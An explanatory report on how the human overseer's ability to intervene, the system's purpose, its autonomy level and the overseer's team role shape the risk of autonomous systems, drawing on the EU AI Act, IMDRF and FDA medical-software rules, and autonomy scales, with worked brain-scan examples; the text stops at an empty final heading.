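# How human intervention and the human's role in a team affect the risk of autonomous systems

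## The four factors and the basic risk calculation

An autonomous system is a machine or program that selects and carries out actions for some period without a person directing each one. Examples include aircraft autopilots, driverless cars, the controllers that run chemical reactors, drones that pick their own targets, and AI agents, which are programs built on language models that work through a task in many steps. Any of these can hurt people or destroy something valuable. The organisations that run them commonly rely on a person to step in before that happens, so someone has to estimate how much that person lowers the risk.

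The risk of an autonomous system depends on its purpose, how much it does on its own, whether a person can stop or correct it in time, and that person's role in the wider team. All but the last of these factors already appear in European law.

### Terms

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives a similar definition of an autonomous system, adapted from the US Department of Defense's definition of an autonomous weapon. The Department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, can select and engage targets with no further input from an operator. Devitt generalizes this to any system that, once activated, "can act without further intervention by an operator". The definition includes systems that a supervisor can override, so autonomy does not mean that people are absent. For example, an autopilot is autonomous while it flies the aircraft without input from the two pilots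 in the cockpit.

A hazard is a possible source of harm, such as toxic gas in a tank or the explosive that a drone carries. Severity is how bad the harm would be. A hazard can exist for years without hurting anyone, so risk assessors use a separate term, demand, for an occasion when harm will follow unless someone or something intervenes. Examples are a car drifting towards a barrier and an agent about to delete the only copy of a database.

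An intervention is any human action that prevents, stops, corrects or reverses what the system does. An override is an intervention that replaces the system's decision or action with a human one, and it can be a veto, a takeover or a shutdown. Restoring deleted files from a backup is an intervention but not an override, because the deletion has already happened. People can intervene only if someone can see what the system is doing, which is why *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (2026) treats review as a precondition of continuous human control.

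### In, on and out of the loop

People commonly relate to an autonomous system in one of three ways. A person in the loop approves each action before the system takes it. A person on the loop watches while the system acts and may step in. When people are out of the loop, nobody can intervene before the harm is done.

Whether an operator is in, on or out of the loop depends on how people choose to run a machine as well as on what it can do. Ukrainian intelligence described the V2U, a drone that Russia deployed in February 2025, as able to find, select and attack targets with no operator involved, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (2026). A drone used this way has its operator out of the loop. The American company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, since the drone can run a whole mission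 while a supervisor watches. But in a 2023 interview, its chief executive said that the operator still decides whether to attack, which puts the operator in the loop.

Each arrangement has its own weakness. Requiring a person to approve every action gives the strongest control but is also the slowest option, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out, and it becomes rubber-stamping when the volume is high. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) recommends a human in the loop where wrong decisions can do serious damage, as in healthcare or policing, but adds that this is often impractical because decisions come too fast. Watching scales better than approving, but it requires a person to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens. Psychologists use the term "out-of-the-loop" problem for cases where a supervisor who is supposedly on the loop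 has lost track of the situation.

Some writers add a person "over the loop", who sets the system's objectives and reviews its overall performance. This review may improve later results, but it comes too late for a demand that has already arisen, so a risk calculation counts that demand as having nobody in the loop. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* recommends layering the arrangements according to the stakes, with individual approval for, say, transactions above a set value or decisions about vulnerable people.

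AI agents still normally rely on people. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed agent systems in 26 domains. Of those systems, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a human intervened, and 74% relied mainly on human evaluation.

### What European law already counts

The EU's AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for "high-risk" systems, which Article 6 identifies partly through a list of uses in an annex. Article 7 lets the European Commission add uses that pose a risk at least equal to that of uses already listed, and it sets out the criteria the Commission must consider. Criterion (a) is the system's intended purpose. Criterion (d) covers both autonomy and intervention, since it combines how far the system acts on its own with "the possibility for a human to override" a potentially harmful decision or recommendation.

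Criterion (i), on whether an outcome is easy to correct or reverse, is also relevant to human intervention. Under it, the Commission may not treat outcomes that damage health, safety or fundamental rights as easily reversible. A person who can only repair things afterwards therefore does little to lower the assessed risk when the damage is an injury.

The wording of these criteria has not changed since the Act was adopted, but they do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), a package of amendments adopted in July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules, including Article 7, to December 2027 for the listed uses and August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU product law. Article 7 is also limited as a guide to risk because it gives no weights or formula for the criteria. It covers whole categories of use, so a hospital cannot use it to determine whether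 its own installation is safe.

A larger difficulty is that criterion (d) covers only the "possibility" of an override. A stop button makes an override possible, whether or not anyone will press it in time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sets stricter conditions: for their approval to be much more than a formality, reviewers must have usable evidence, enough time to weigh it, the power to intervene and a way to change the result.

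### Why the team has to be added

None of the eleven criteria in Article 7 concerns the overseer's position among other people. Two deal with dependence and imbalances of power, but only for the people the system might harm. The criteria mention the overseer only as "a human" who could override the system.

In practice, human overseers have colleagues, bosses and other work. In December 2023 an air traffic controller missed a chance to land an aircraft earlier after its crew had declared a fuel emergency. British accident investigators found that the controller "was faced with a complex and high workload scenario". An assessor who asked only whether a human could have intervened would have answered yes without considering that workload.

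In *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025) described an invented case, inspired by that incident, in which an AI tool recommends landing sequences to a controller. If a recommendation takes too long to understand, the controller may learn to ignore the tool, which wastes it, or may start accepting its advice unread, which removes the human check even though the controller is still present. Both problems arise from how the tool and controller work together, so examining each separately could miss them.

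*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) divides an overseer's capacity to intervene into authority, skill, willingness, awareness of the situation and, where several people share the job, coordination between them. Authority and coordination depend on the organisation, and willingness partly does too, because it depends on how much responsibility people feel. The same pilot or nurse can therefore be a good safeguard in one team and a poor one in another, so the person's role needs to be a separate factor from whether an override is possible.

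### The calculation

Risk assessors usually combine how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. For a system that relies on human intervention, a simple version is:

**expected harm per year = demands per year × probability that intervention fails × severity**

"Expected" here means the long-run average. The probability that intervention fails is the share of demands on which the people responsible do not prevent the harm, whether because they did not notice the problem, froze, did the wrong thing or had no time.

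Suppose a system produces two demands a year and every harmful event counts as one unit of severity. If intervention fails one time in ten, the result is 2 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.2 harmful events a year, or one every five years. If it fails half the time, the result is 2 × 0.5 × 1 = 1 harmful event a year.

| Who might intervene | Probability of failure | Harmful events per year |
|---|---|---|
| People who miss one demand in ten | 0.1 | 0.2 |
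| People who miss half the demands | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| Nobody | 1 | 2.0 |

The machine, its software, its location and its rate of two demands a year are the same in every row, so testing the machine alone would give identical results each time. The fivefold difference between the first two rows comes entirely from the people. To make up for the weaker team by engineering alone, the manufacturer would have to cut demands from two a year to 0.4, or one every two and a half years.

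The bottom row shows what it means to "credit" a human. With nobody to intervene, the system causes 2.0 harmful events a year. An assessor who records 0.2 is crediting the human with preventing 90% of the harm, and should have evidence for that.

Purpose largely determines severity and also affects how often demands arise. Autonomy affects the number of demands and the time people have to respond to each one. The means of intervention and the person's role in the team affect risk by changing the probability of failure.

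The formula also applies to a person in the loop, though the demands are harder to spot. Suppose an agent asks for approval 10,000 times a year and two of those requests would cause harm. Those two requests are the demands, and intervention fails whenever the approver clicks "yes" to one of them. The other 9,998 requests matter because they wear down the approver's attention. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, describe this as "approval fatigue", in which users who approve prompt after prompt stop looking closely at what they approve.

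Systems with nearly the same unaided accuracy can also need different amounts of human work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* reports a comparison of two systems whose unaided accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. To reach 76% reliability, one needed 39.2% human review and the other 29.6%.

The model is crude in ways that matter. It assumes that a successful intervention prevents all the harm and a failed one prevents none. Its use of an average also hides the difference between one death every year and a thousand deaths once in a thousand years, which most people would not regard as the same risk. Improving one factor can also change the others. Mitchell and colleagues repeat the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 point that operators' skills and awareness fade as automated systems become more capable. Suppose an upgrade halves the demands from two a year to one, but operators who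 now have less practice fail three times in ten instead of one in ten. Expected harm then rises from 0.2 to 0.3, even though the machine has improved.

*A Risk-Based Regulatory Approach to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Blanchard, Novelli and colleagues) recommends judging both a probability and the strength of the knowledge behind it. A human failure rate of one in ten deserves more trust if it comes from hundreds of realistic trials than if it was estimated in a meeting.

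### Proportional safeguards

Safeguards cost money and slow work down, so regulators generally want them to be proportional to the risk. Many standards do this by sorting systems into risk classes, each with its own required safeguards. British safety law follows the principle that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which Blanchard and colleagues describe as dividing risks into unacceptable, tolerable and broadly acceptable.

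A wrong estimate of how often operators fail can lead to the wrong safeguards. Suppose a system has two independent demands a year, each causing harm if the operator misses it, and a rule requires an automatic cut-off whenever expected harm exceeds 0.5 events a year. An assessor who believes that operators miss one demand in ten calculates 0.2 events a year and leaves the cut-off out. If operators actually miss half, the true figure is 1.0 and the rule requires a cut-off that the system lacks. The mistake may take time to notice, because even at that miss rate one year in four will pass without harm. An assessor who overestimates the miss rate may pay for an unnecessary cut-off, but that expense is visible in the budget.

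The AI Act has a version of this problem. Under Article 7, the possibility of a human override counts towards a lower risk. The Commission could in principle keep a use off the high-risk list for that reason, and the Article 14 duty to make human oversight effective would then not apply to it.

### Human intervention as risk management

The AI Act does not cover military AI, but lawyers who work on weapons have been moving towards the same kind of calculation. Tim McFarland, a legal scholar at the University of Queensland, notes that the law of armed conflict prescribes no particular type or amount of human intervention. In *Minimum levels of human intervention in autonomous attacks*, a summary of a 2022 journal article, he infers a minimum from existing duties: people must be able to intervene enough to meet their legal obligations in an attack. They need enough information about the attack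 and the weapon's behaviour, and enough ability to change that behaviour as circumstances change.

McFarland notes that some treaty provisions suggest a very high standard of human intervention, yet armed forces have long used missiles that nobody can steer after launch and mines that lie unsupervised for long periods. He proposes treating the legal requirement as risk management, in which the responsible person watches for developments that would unacceptably raise the risk of a violation and responds to them. This report calls each such development a demand. McFarland identifies some sources of risk that manual weapons do not share, including the behaviour of complex control software and the "runaway failure" of a weapon that nobody can stop.

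On this reading, a weapon with very little human intervention might still be lawful if it seldom creates a demand. JURIST's *Autonomous Weapons Are Outrunning the Law That Governs Them* (2026) places McFarland among the more permissive voices for that reason. But his approach can permit a weapon only if the risk can be estimated, and Blanchard and colleagues, who cite him as part of a wider turn towards risk management, see two obstacles. The behaviour of these weapons in the field is hard to predict, which undermines any estimate of how often demands will arise. There is also no obvious international community whose tolerance for risk should set the limit.

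There is also no figure for human failure. The Pentagon requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, but Just Security reports that the phrase has no agreed definition. In 2016 the US mission to the United Nations said the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the setting in which a weapon operates. To apply McFarland's test, a commander would still have to find out how often a supervisor in that setting catches the weapon's mistakes.

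## Purpose: why the same software can carry different risks

A system's purpose largely determines how severe the harm from its mistakes could be. It also determines what people must do to keep those mistakes from hurting anyone. Medical software is a clear example of both effects, because a hospital can use the same program for several purposes without changing its code.

Consider an invented algorithm that looks for bleeding in the brain on CT scans, which are cross-sectional X-ray images. A brain bleed can kill within hours. A hospital could use the algorithm in three ways:

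- To sort the queue. The algorithm moves suspicious scans to the top of the list, and a doctor still reads every scan.
- As a second reader. A doctor reads the scan and records a finding, then the algorithm checks it, and the doctor looks again if the two disagree.
- To diagnose alone. The algorithm's result goes straight into the patient's record, and no doctor reads the scan.

Suppose the hospital takes 10,000 scans a year and 200 of them show a bleed. The algorithm misses 10% of the bleeds and wrongly flags 5% of the 9,800 scans without one. A doctor working without it also misses 10% of the bleeds. The algorithm misses 20 bleeds and raises 490 false alarms a year however the hospital uses it, but the consequences depend on the use.

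| Use | The 20 bleeds the algorithm misses | The 490 false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Sorting the queue | The doctor finds 18, later than usual, and misses 2 | The doctor reads healthy scans early |
| Second reader | The doctor has already found 18 and misses 2 | The doctor looks again at healthy scans |
| Diagnosing alone | Nobody finds any of them | 490 healthy people get a diagnosis of brain bleeding |

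These figures assume that the doctor and the algorithm make mistakes independently, and that a doctor who has found a bleed sticks to that finding when the algorithm disagrees.

The doctor's role differs in each row. When the algorithm sorts the queue, the doctor has to reach any patient it wrongly placed near the bottom before that patient deteriorates. When the algorithm is a second reader, the doctor has to read each scan as carefully as if working without it. The algorithm then flags 18 of the 20 bleeds the doctor misses, so only 2 of the 200 go undetected. When the algorithm diagnoses alone, an assessor cannot count on a doctor to catch its errors.

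### The IMDRF matrix

The International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), a group of national regulators that writes common guidance, published the framework *Software as a Medical Device* in 2014. It ranks uses of medical software in four categories, from I for the lowest impact on patients to IV for the highest, based on what the software's output is for and how ill the patient is.

Medical software's output can serve three purposes. Software informs clinical management if it offers options or background without triggering immediate or near-term action. It drives clinical management if it helps a doctor diagnose, guides the next test or treatment, or triages patients. It treats or diagnoses if someone will act on the output itself, immediately or soon.

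A patient's situation is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death or long-term disability. It is serious if accuracy is vital to avoid unnecessary interventions, or if timely treatment is important to limit irreversible harm. In a non-serious situation, accuracy is still important, but lasting harm does not depend on it.

| State of the patient | Inform | Drive management | Treat or diagnose |
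|---|---|---|---|
| Critical | II | III | IV |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Non-serious | I | I | II |

A suspected brain bleed is a critical condition. Software that sorts the queue of brain scans is doing triage, which counts as driving clinical management, so it falls in category III. Software that acts as a second reader is also in category III because it helps a doctor diagnose. Software that diagnoses the bleed alone is in category IV. If the same kind of algorithm diagnosed a non-serious skin condition alone, it would be only in category II, lower than the software that sorts brain scans, even though a doctor reads every one of those scans.

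The matrix does not account for how likely a mistake is, so an algorithm that misses 1% of bleeds gets the same category as one that misses 30%. It also puts the queue sorter and the second reader in the same category, although the sorter can harm patients by delaying a reading and the second reader by falsely reassuring a doctor. The boundaries between categories are also open to argument. A manufacturer might say its second reader only informs the doctor, which would lower it to category II, but that is hard to defend if a flag makes the doctor recheck the scan immediately.

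In January 2025 IMDRF published a further document, *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025). IMDRF (2024) had said the document was meant to add to the 2014 concepts by encouraging clear statements of intended purpose and offering a general strategy for describing risks specific to software. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) noted that the draft did not follow the approach of the 2014 document. The draft started from the idea that wrong information can itself be a hazard, because it can lead a user to do the wrong thing. On this view, a program that becomes less accurate is a safety problem even if it doesn't crash.

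In the final version, IMDRF also reminds manufacturers to reconsider the risk when they update the software, according to RAPS (2025), a professional society for regulatory specialists. IMDRF warned against using the document as a checklist. The matrix is still used alongside it. APACMed (2025), a medical technology trade association, cites the 2014 document for risk categories and the 2025 document for describing software and its risks. For the brain-scan algorithm, the categories stay the same, but a manufacturer following the 2025 guidance would have to explain separately how a late reading and a false reassurance could hurt someone.

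### The FDA's test for decision support

US law makes the human's contribution part of the definition of a medical device. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that supports clinical decisions from that definition, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does not regulate it as a device. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (FDA, 2026) explains the exclusion. The current version, dated 29 January 2026, replaced one issued 23 days earlier.

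The CITI Program, a training organisation, summarizes four criteria that software must meet to qualify. It must not analyse medical images or signals from diagnostic equipment. It must display or analyse medical information, such as patient data or guidelines. It must support a healthcare professional's decisions about prevention, diagnosis or treatment. Finally, the manufacturer must intend the professional to be able to review the basis for each recommendation independently, rather than rely primarily on the software.

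The brain-scan algorithm analyses images, so it fails the first criterion in all three uses, even if a doctor reads every scan. The fourth criterion matters for other software, such as a program that recommends a drug for weak bones based on a patient's age, test results and written X-ray report. If the program shows which guideline it applied and which facts it used, a doctor can check the reasoning and reject it. If it shows only a drug name, the doctor can still accept or refuse the recommendation but has little to review.

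Independent review also takes time. In its 2022 guidance, the FDA treated software for time-critical decisions as failing the third criterion. *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026), by the law firm Covington, explains that the agency now considers time pressure under the fourth criterion instead, because a professional in a hurry may be unable to review the recommendation. Covington thinks the agency's overall approach is unchanged and points out that the FDA still has not said when a decision counts as time-critical. According to the National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is when it judges whether independent review is possible.

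The FDA has become more lenient in another respect. Previously, software outside device regulation could offer only a list of treatment options. According to the law firm Hooper Lundy, the agency now says it will not enforce device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria. Manufacturers therefore don't have to add inappropriate options just to make a list. But a doctor given a single recommendation can accept it without comparing at least some alternatives, as a list would require. This makes the fourth criterion more important.

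### Leaving the high-risk class in Europe

The EU's AI Act classifies an AI system as high-risk in two cases. The first is when the system is itself a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and the product needs an independent conformity assessment. The second is when the system has a use listed in Annex III, which covers eight areas, such as education, employment and border control. Article 6(3) lets the maker of a system with a listed use take it out of the high-risk class if the system meets at least one of four conditions.

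The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026, gives examples for each condition. The underlying idea is that such systems do not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

| Condition | Could leave the class | Would stay in it |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow procedural task | Sorting school applications by the grade applied for | Ranking documents or labelling them "useful" or "less useful" |
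| Improving completed human work | Flagging contradictions in a finished report | Replacing a finished decision with a substantially different one |
| Detecting deviations from past decisions, without replacing or influencing the human's assessment unless a person properly reviews it | Showing officials where a completed eligibility check differs from earlier ones | Proposing a new assessment from criteria learned from past decisions |
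| Preparatory task | Finding the laws relevant to a benefits claim | Recommending how to decide that claim |

A system that profiles people stays high-risk even if it meets one of the conditions. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate something about a person, such as their health, reliability or performance at work. Software that predicts whether a traveller will break the law profiles people, while software that checks cargo for customs violations using container numbers and routes does not.

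The Article 6(3) exemption covers only the Annex III route, so the brain-scan algorithm cannot use it if it enters the high-risk class as a medical device. Diagnostic software normally needs an independent assessment under current EU device law, so all three uses would be high-risk. Even if the exemption were available, the algorithm would probably not qualify. It ranks patients when it sorts the queue, can reverse a doctor's finding when it acts as second reader, and decides the outcome when it diagnoses alone. Evaluating a patient's health from a scan also looks like profiling.

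This part of the law could still change. In December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform of EU device law that would relax classification for certain devices, according to regulatory consultant Marcelo Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. The TÜV-Verband, Germany's association of technical inspection companies, warned in *EU-Beratungen zu MDR/IVDR* (2026) that the reform could take medical devices out of the AI Act.

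For listed uses, the Commission gives almost no weight to having a human in the loop, reasoning that a person's involvement cannot change what a system is for. What people do can help to show that a task is procedural or preparatory, or that it only improves finished work. But a maker cannot take a system out of the high-risk class "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". The Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, so if oversight were a reason to leave the class, makers could escape the duty by promising to fulfil it. This is stricter than Article 7, under which the Commission considers whether people can override a system when deciding what to add to the list.

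The Commission reads the conditions in Article 6(3) narrowly, but a system that meets one of them is exempt even if some risk remains. Nobody has to assess separately how large that risk is.

### When the European rules apply

The European Union postponed the high-risk rules because technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that will enforce them. The rules now apply to listed uses from 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and to regulated products from 2 August 2028 instead of 2 August 2027.

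The standards matter because a maker that follows them is legally presumed to comply. European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. The European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026, lists one standard as published, on quality management, and the rest as still in development.

If a maker lawfully sells one unit of a model before the relevant date, it can keep selling that model afterwards without meeting the Act's high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A maker that starts selling a brain-scan reader to private clinics in July 2028 could therefore sell the same design for years without meeting these requirements, though medical device law would still apply.

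The classification guidelines are also late. The Commission missed its original deadline of 2 February 2026, and *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), from the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded, reported that the Commission planned to adopt a final version by the end of the year. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can authoritatively interpret the Act.

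### Makers who classify their own systems

Under Article 6(3), the company that decides whether a system is high-risk would also pay for the extra safeguards, so it has a reason to describe a recommendation as "preparatory". The same problem arises in the United States, where a manufacturer normally judges for itself whether its software falls outside the definition of a device.

The EU requires a maker that uses the exemption to document its reasoning before it sells the system, show that reasoning to national authorities on request, and register the system in an EU database. Authorities can penalize misclassification, as the law firm Barnes & Thornburg explains in *European Commission's Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*. The 2026 amendments kept the register but shortened the registration form. Makers no longer have to enter a summary of their grounds for the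 exemption, so outsiders have less information they can use to challenge it.

Makers might also try to avoid the high-risk class by splitting a system into parts that look harmless. Suppose one module extracts facts from job applications, another compares them with the job description and a third ranks the applicants. The first might qualify as performing a narrow procedural task if a company sold it alone. The European Commission would assess all three together if their joint output materially influences decisions about applicants, and it applies the same rule to AI agents that work together.

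Under the amended Act, AI in a regulated product does not count as a safety component if it is used only for convenience, user assistance or better performance. But it does count if its failure would endanger health or safety, however the maker describes it.

These answers depend on someone checking, because the maker can use the exemption without outside approval. An authority that never requests the documents will not discover that a "preparatory" tool has been ranking people.

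### Users who drift from the stated purpose

Suppose the hospital buys the brain-scan algorithm to sort its queue. At first, doctors read every scan. But the flagged scans contain nearly all the bleeds, so the busy department gradually starts treating unflagged scans as clear and stops reading them. It is now using the same software to rule out bleeds as well as to sort the queue.

The algorithm still misses 20 of the 200 bleeds, and now no doctor reads those scans. Doctors also miss 10% of the 180 bleeds that it flags, which is another 18. The hospital therefore misses 38 bleeds a year, almost twice the 20 that a doctor reading every scan would miss.

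EU law distinguishes a system's intended purpose from "reasonably foreseeable misuse", meaning a predictable use outside that purpose. The maker's instructions, advertising, sales materials and technical documents all help define the intended purpose. The European Commission therefore says that excluding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's examples or marketing promote them. The Commission also treats a general-purpose system as high-risk if its maker presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses.

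A customer also takes on the maker's legal duties if it changes a system's purpose so that the system becomes high-risk, or makes a substantial modification to one that already was. Under the 2026 amendments, the original maker must then share technical documents and known failure modes with the customer, unless it clearly specified that nobody should turn its system into a high-risk one. This exception protects the maker from customers who ignore its instructions, but it can leave the newly responsible customer without the information it needs most.

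These rules suit deliberate changes better than gradual ones. No manager in the invented hospital decided to let the algorithm diagnose alone, so perhaps nobody would reconsider the legal position. IMDRF's 2025 advice to reassess risk after software updates would not apply either, because nobody updated the software. To notice the change, the hospital would have to track how many unflagged scans its doctors open.

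### Advice that becomes a decision

The stated purpose can also stay the same while the human contributes less. Suppose the hospital uses the algorithm as a second reader but lets doctors see its result before they record their own. On half the scans, they accept the result without looking at the scan, though a doctor's name is still on every report. Among the 100 bleeds in that half, the algorithm misses 10. In the other half, there is 1 bleed that both the doctor and the algorithm miss. The hospital now misses 11 bleeds a year instead of 2, and 245 healthy people get a false diagnosis.

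Automation bias is psychologists' term for the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking it oneself. The term appears in the title of the law firm Cooley's review of the FDA's guidance, *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026). The FDA addresses this bias by calling for the basis of a recommendation to be reviewable, and it is wary of software that leaves no time for review. The Commission looks instead at what the system produces, and treats a system as playing a decisive role if its maker intends it to give a specific recommendation or evaluation of a case, even though a human makes the final decision.

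The Commission's approach is harder to get around because it does not depend on how diligent the human is. It is also less precise, because it treats a doctor who rejects bad advice nine times in ten the same as one who never reads the advice. The FDA's test takes independent review into account, but the statutory wording quoted by Hardian Health, a consultancy, concerns what the software is intended to enable. A manufacturer can therefore meet the test without measuring how often doctors carry out the review.

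## Measuring how autonomous a system really is

When the doctors stopped opening unflagged scans, their hospital's algorithm became more autonomous, though its code had not changed. Its nominal autonomy, the amount stated in the specification, was still limited to sorting a queue. Its real autonomy, meaning what it could do in practice before any person acted, now included clearing a patient. Risk depends on real autonomy, because that determines how many mistakes take effect before anyone can stop them. Most published scales measure something closer to nominal autonomy.

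### The main scales

The oldest scale still in wide use comes from Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, a review of how people operate underwater vehicles from a distance. It has ten levels, which engineers now usually word roughly like this:

1. The person decides and acts without help.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. The computer narrows the options to a few.
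4. The computer suggests one option.
5. The computer carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. The computer gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. The computer acts, then informs the person.
8. The computer acts, and informs the person only if asked.
9. The computer acts, and informs the person only if its own program calls for it.
10. The computer decides and acts without regard to the person.

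For risk, the biggest step is from level 5 to level 6. If the supervisor has fallen asleep, a harmful suggestion goes nowhere at level 5, but at level 6 the computer carries it out. (The advantage reverses when doing nothing is the danger, as when a reactor is overheating.)

In *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each stage has its own level of automation. For example, when the brain-scan algorithm works as a second reader, the analysis of the scan is highly automated, but the diagnosis is much less so, because the doctor still decides on it.

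Car makers use six levels of driving automation, which the engineering society SAE International defines in *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) by who does the driving on a sustained basis. At Level 0, the driver does all of it. A Level 1 feature helps with either steering or speed, and a Level 2 feature handles both while the driver watches the road. At Level 3, the system does all the driving in certain conditions, but a person must be ready to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs nobody to take over within its conditions, and a Level 5 system can drive anywhere a person could. Goseva-Popstojanova, Hood and colleagues (2025), in *On the Practices of Autonomous Systems Development*, give GM's Super Cruise and Tesla's Full Self-Driving as examples of Level 2, and note that Mercedes-Benz was the first maker certified to sell Level 3 cars.

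An SAE level applies to the feature in use, not to the car, and reflects the role the designers expect the driver to play. A driver who ignores the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver. The level therefore defines the driver's role but isn't evidence that the driver is performing it.

For AI agents, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, proposed five levels named after the user's role.

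| Level | The user is | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Directs the work; the agent acts only on request or with approval |
| 2 | Collaborator | Edits the plan and can take over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may be unable to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck |
| 5 | Observer | Can read the logs and press an emergency off switch |

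Feng and colleagues treat autonomy as a design choice separate from capability. They describe one agent, with the same model, tools and research assignment, working at all five levels of autonomy. A very capable agent can be at level 1 if its developer makes it ask before every step. They also allow the "user" to be another AI agent, so an assessor who reads that an agent has an approver still needs to check whether the approver is a person.

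### One system, two answers

A car whose only automated feature is emergency braking is at Level 0, the lowest level on the SAE scale, because the scale counts only sustained driving automation and the brake acts only for a moment. On Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the same brake is at about level 7, since it acts and the driver finds out afterwards.

Both answers are right, because SAE's scale describes who is driving and the older scale describes who decides on a given action. But they suggest different things about risk. If the brake mistakes a shadow for a pedestrian on a motorway and stops the car, "Level 0" implies that a human was in full control, while "level 7" correctly implies that no human approved the stop.

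A system can also count as having a person in the loop on one scale but not on another. *Designing by Degree* (van Tuijn, van Dijk and colleagues, 2026) adapts an eight-level NASA scale for fleets of uncrewed naval boats. At level 4 of the adapted scale, the software proposes tasks and the operator picks one. If the operator doesn't pick one before a timer runs out, the software goes ahead with its own proposal. The paper classes this as "in the loop", but it looks more like level 6 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, where the system acts unless the operator objects.

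The terms used for AI agents are inconsistent too. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a review of autonomy scales, includes one in which level 2 is "consultant" and level 3 is "collaborator". Feng and colleagues' scale puts these terms in the opposite order because it describes the user's role rather than the AI's. A contract that allows agents "up to consultant level" could therefore mean two different things. Conversions between scales are also imprecise. *An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) matches each of its five levels only to an approximate range on the 1978 scale.

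### The argument over levels

In 2012 the US Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, recommended that the military stop using levels of autonomy. It objected that a single level draws attention to the computer rather than to how the computer and its operator work together. A drone can navigate by itself while a person approves every use of its weapons, so it is at several levels at once. The division of work can also change during a mission, for instance when the weather worsens or the radio link fails.

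In *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (2013), Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues built on the Board's report. The University of Colorado's list of the myths includes the ideas that levels of autonomy are "clearly separated" and that autonomy has only one dimension. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, how well a machine can manage without help, from self-directedness, how free it is from outside control. A single number can't show whether a machine has more freedom than competence, which is the most worrying combination.

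Another criticism of the SAE levels, made in *Technology and Society*, is that numbering them from 0 to 5 makes them look like a roadmap to full automation, whether or not anyone wants full automation.

The main defense of levels is that people need some shared language, especially in law. The trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported that the US Department of Transportation had adopted SAE's levels in its policy on automated vehicles. A regulator can't write a rule for "cars in which the driver may look away" without defining that category. Van Tuijn and colleagues also defend levels as a way for designers, commanders and policymakers to talk to each other, though they gave each level a descriptive name because a number alone can leave its meaning unclear.

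However, their own trial supports part of the objection. Two naval experts tried interfaces based on level 4 and level 6, and neither level was the clear favourite in every situation. The researchers then built a version that mixed the levels. Its software gathered and interpreted information largely on its own but needed approval for safety-critical actions. Two more experts preferred this kind of mix. Four people is a very small sample, but the result matches what Parasuraman and colleagues proposed in 2000.

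The Department of Defense has not entirely abandoned levels. Its *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) still contains a diagram of "levels of human interaction". The guidebook also describes the department's models and measures of how people and autonomous systems work together as not yet mature.

Drivers can use automation levels to tell whether they need to watch the road, but the levels are a poor basis for estimating how often drivers actually do. An assessor needs to know how often drivers watch the road before crediting them with preventing harm.

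### Autonomy in the EU's guidelines

European law does not use a scale to measure autonomy. The AI Act covers systems that "operate with varying levels of autonomy", and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) explain the phrase in terms of human involvement and human intervention. The levels range from systems that people operate entirely by hand to systems that can run with no human involvement.

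Any system with "some degree of independence of action" meets the definition's autonomy condition. A program that needs someone to type in its data still qualifies if it produces an output that nobody controlled or specified exactly. The brain-scan algorithm would therefore meet the condition in all three uses.

This threshold helps decide whether the Act applies, but it can't be used to rank the systems that pass it. The Commission says that a system able to run with little or no human intervention may create extra risks in high-risk areas, and that makers should consider the level of autonomy when they design human oversight, but it leaves them to work out how to measure that level. Its idea of human involvement is also broad. It includes indirect involvement through automated controls that let people delegate or supervise, so a supervisor who never looks at the screen could arguably count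 as involved.

### What to observe instead of the label

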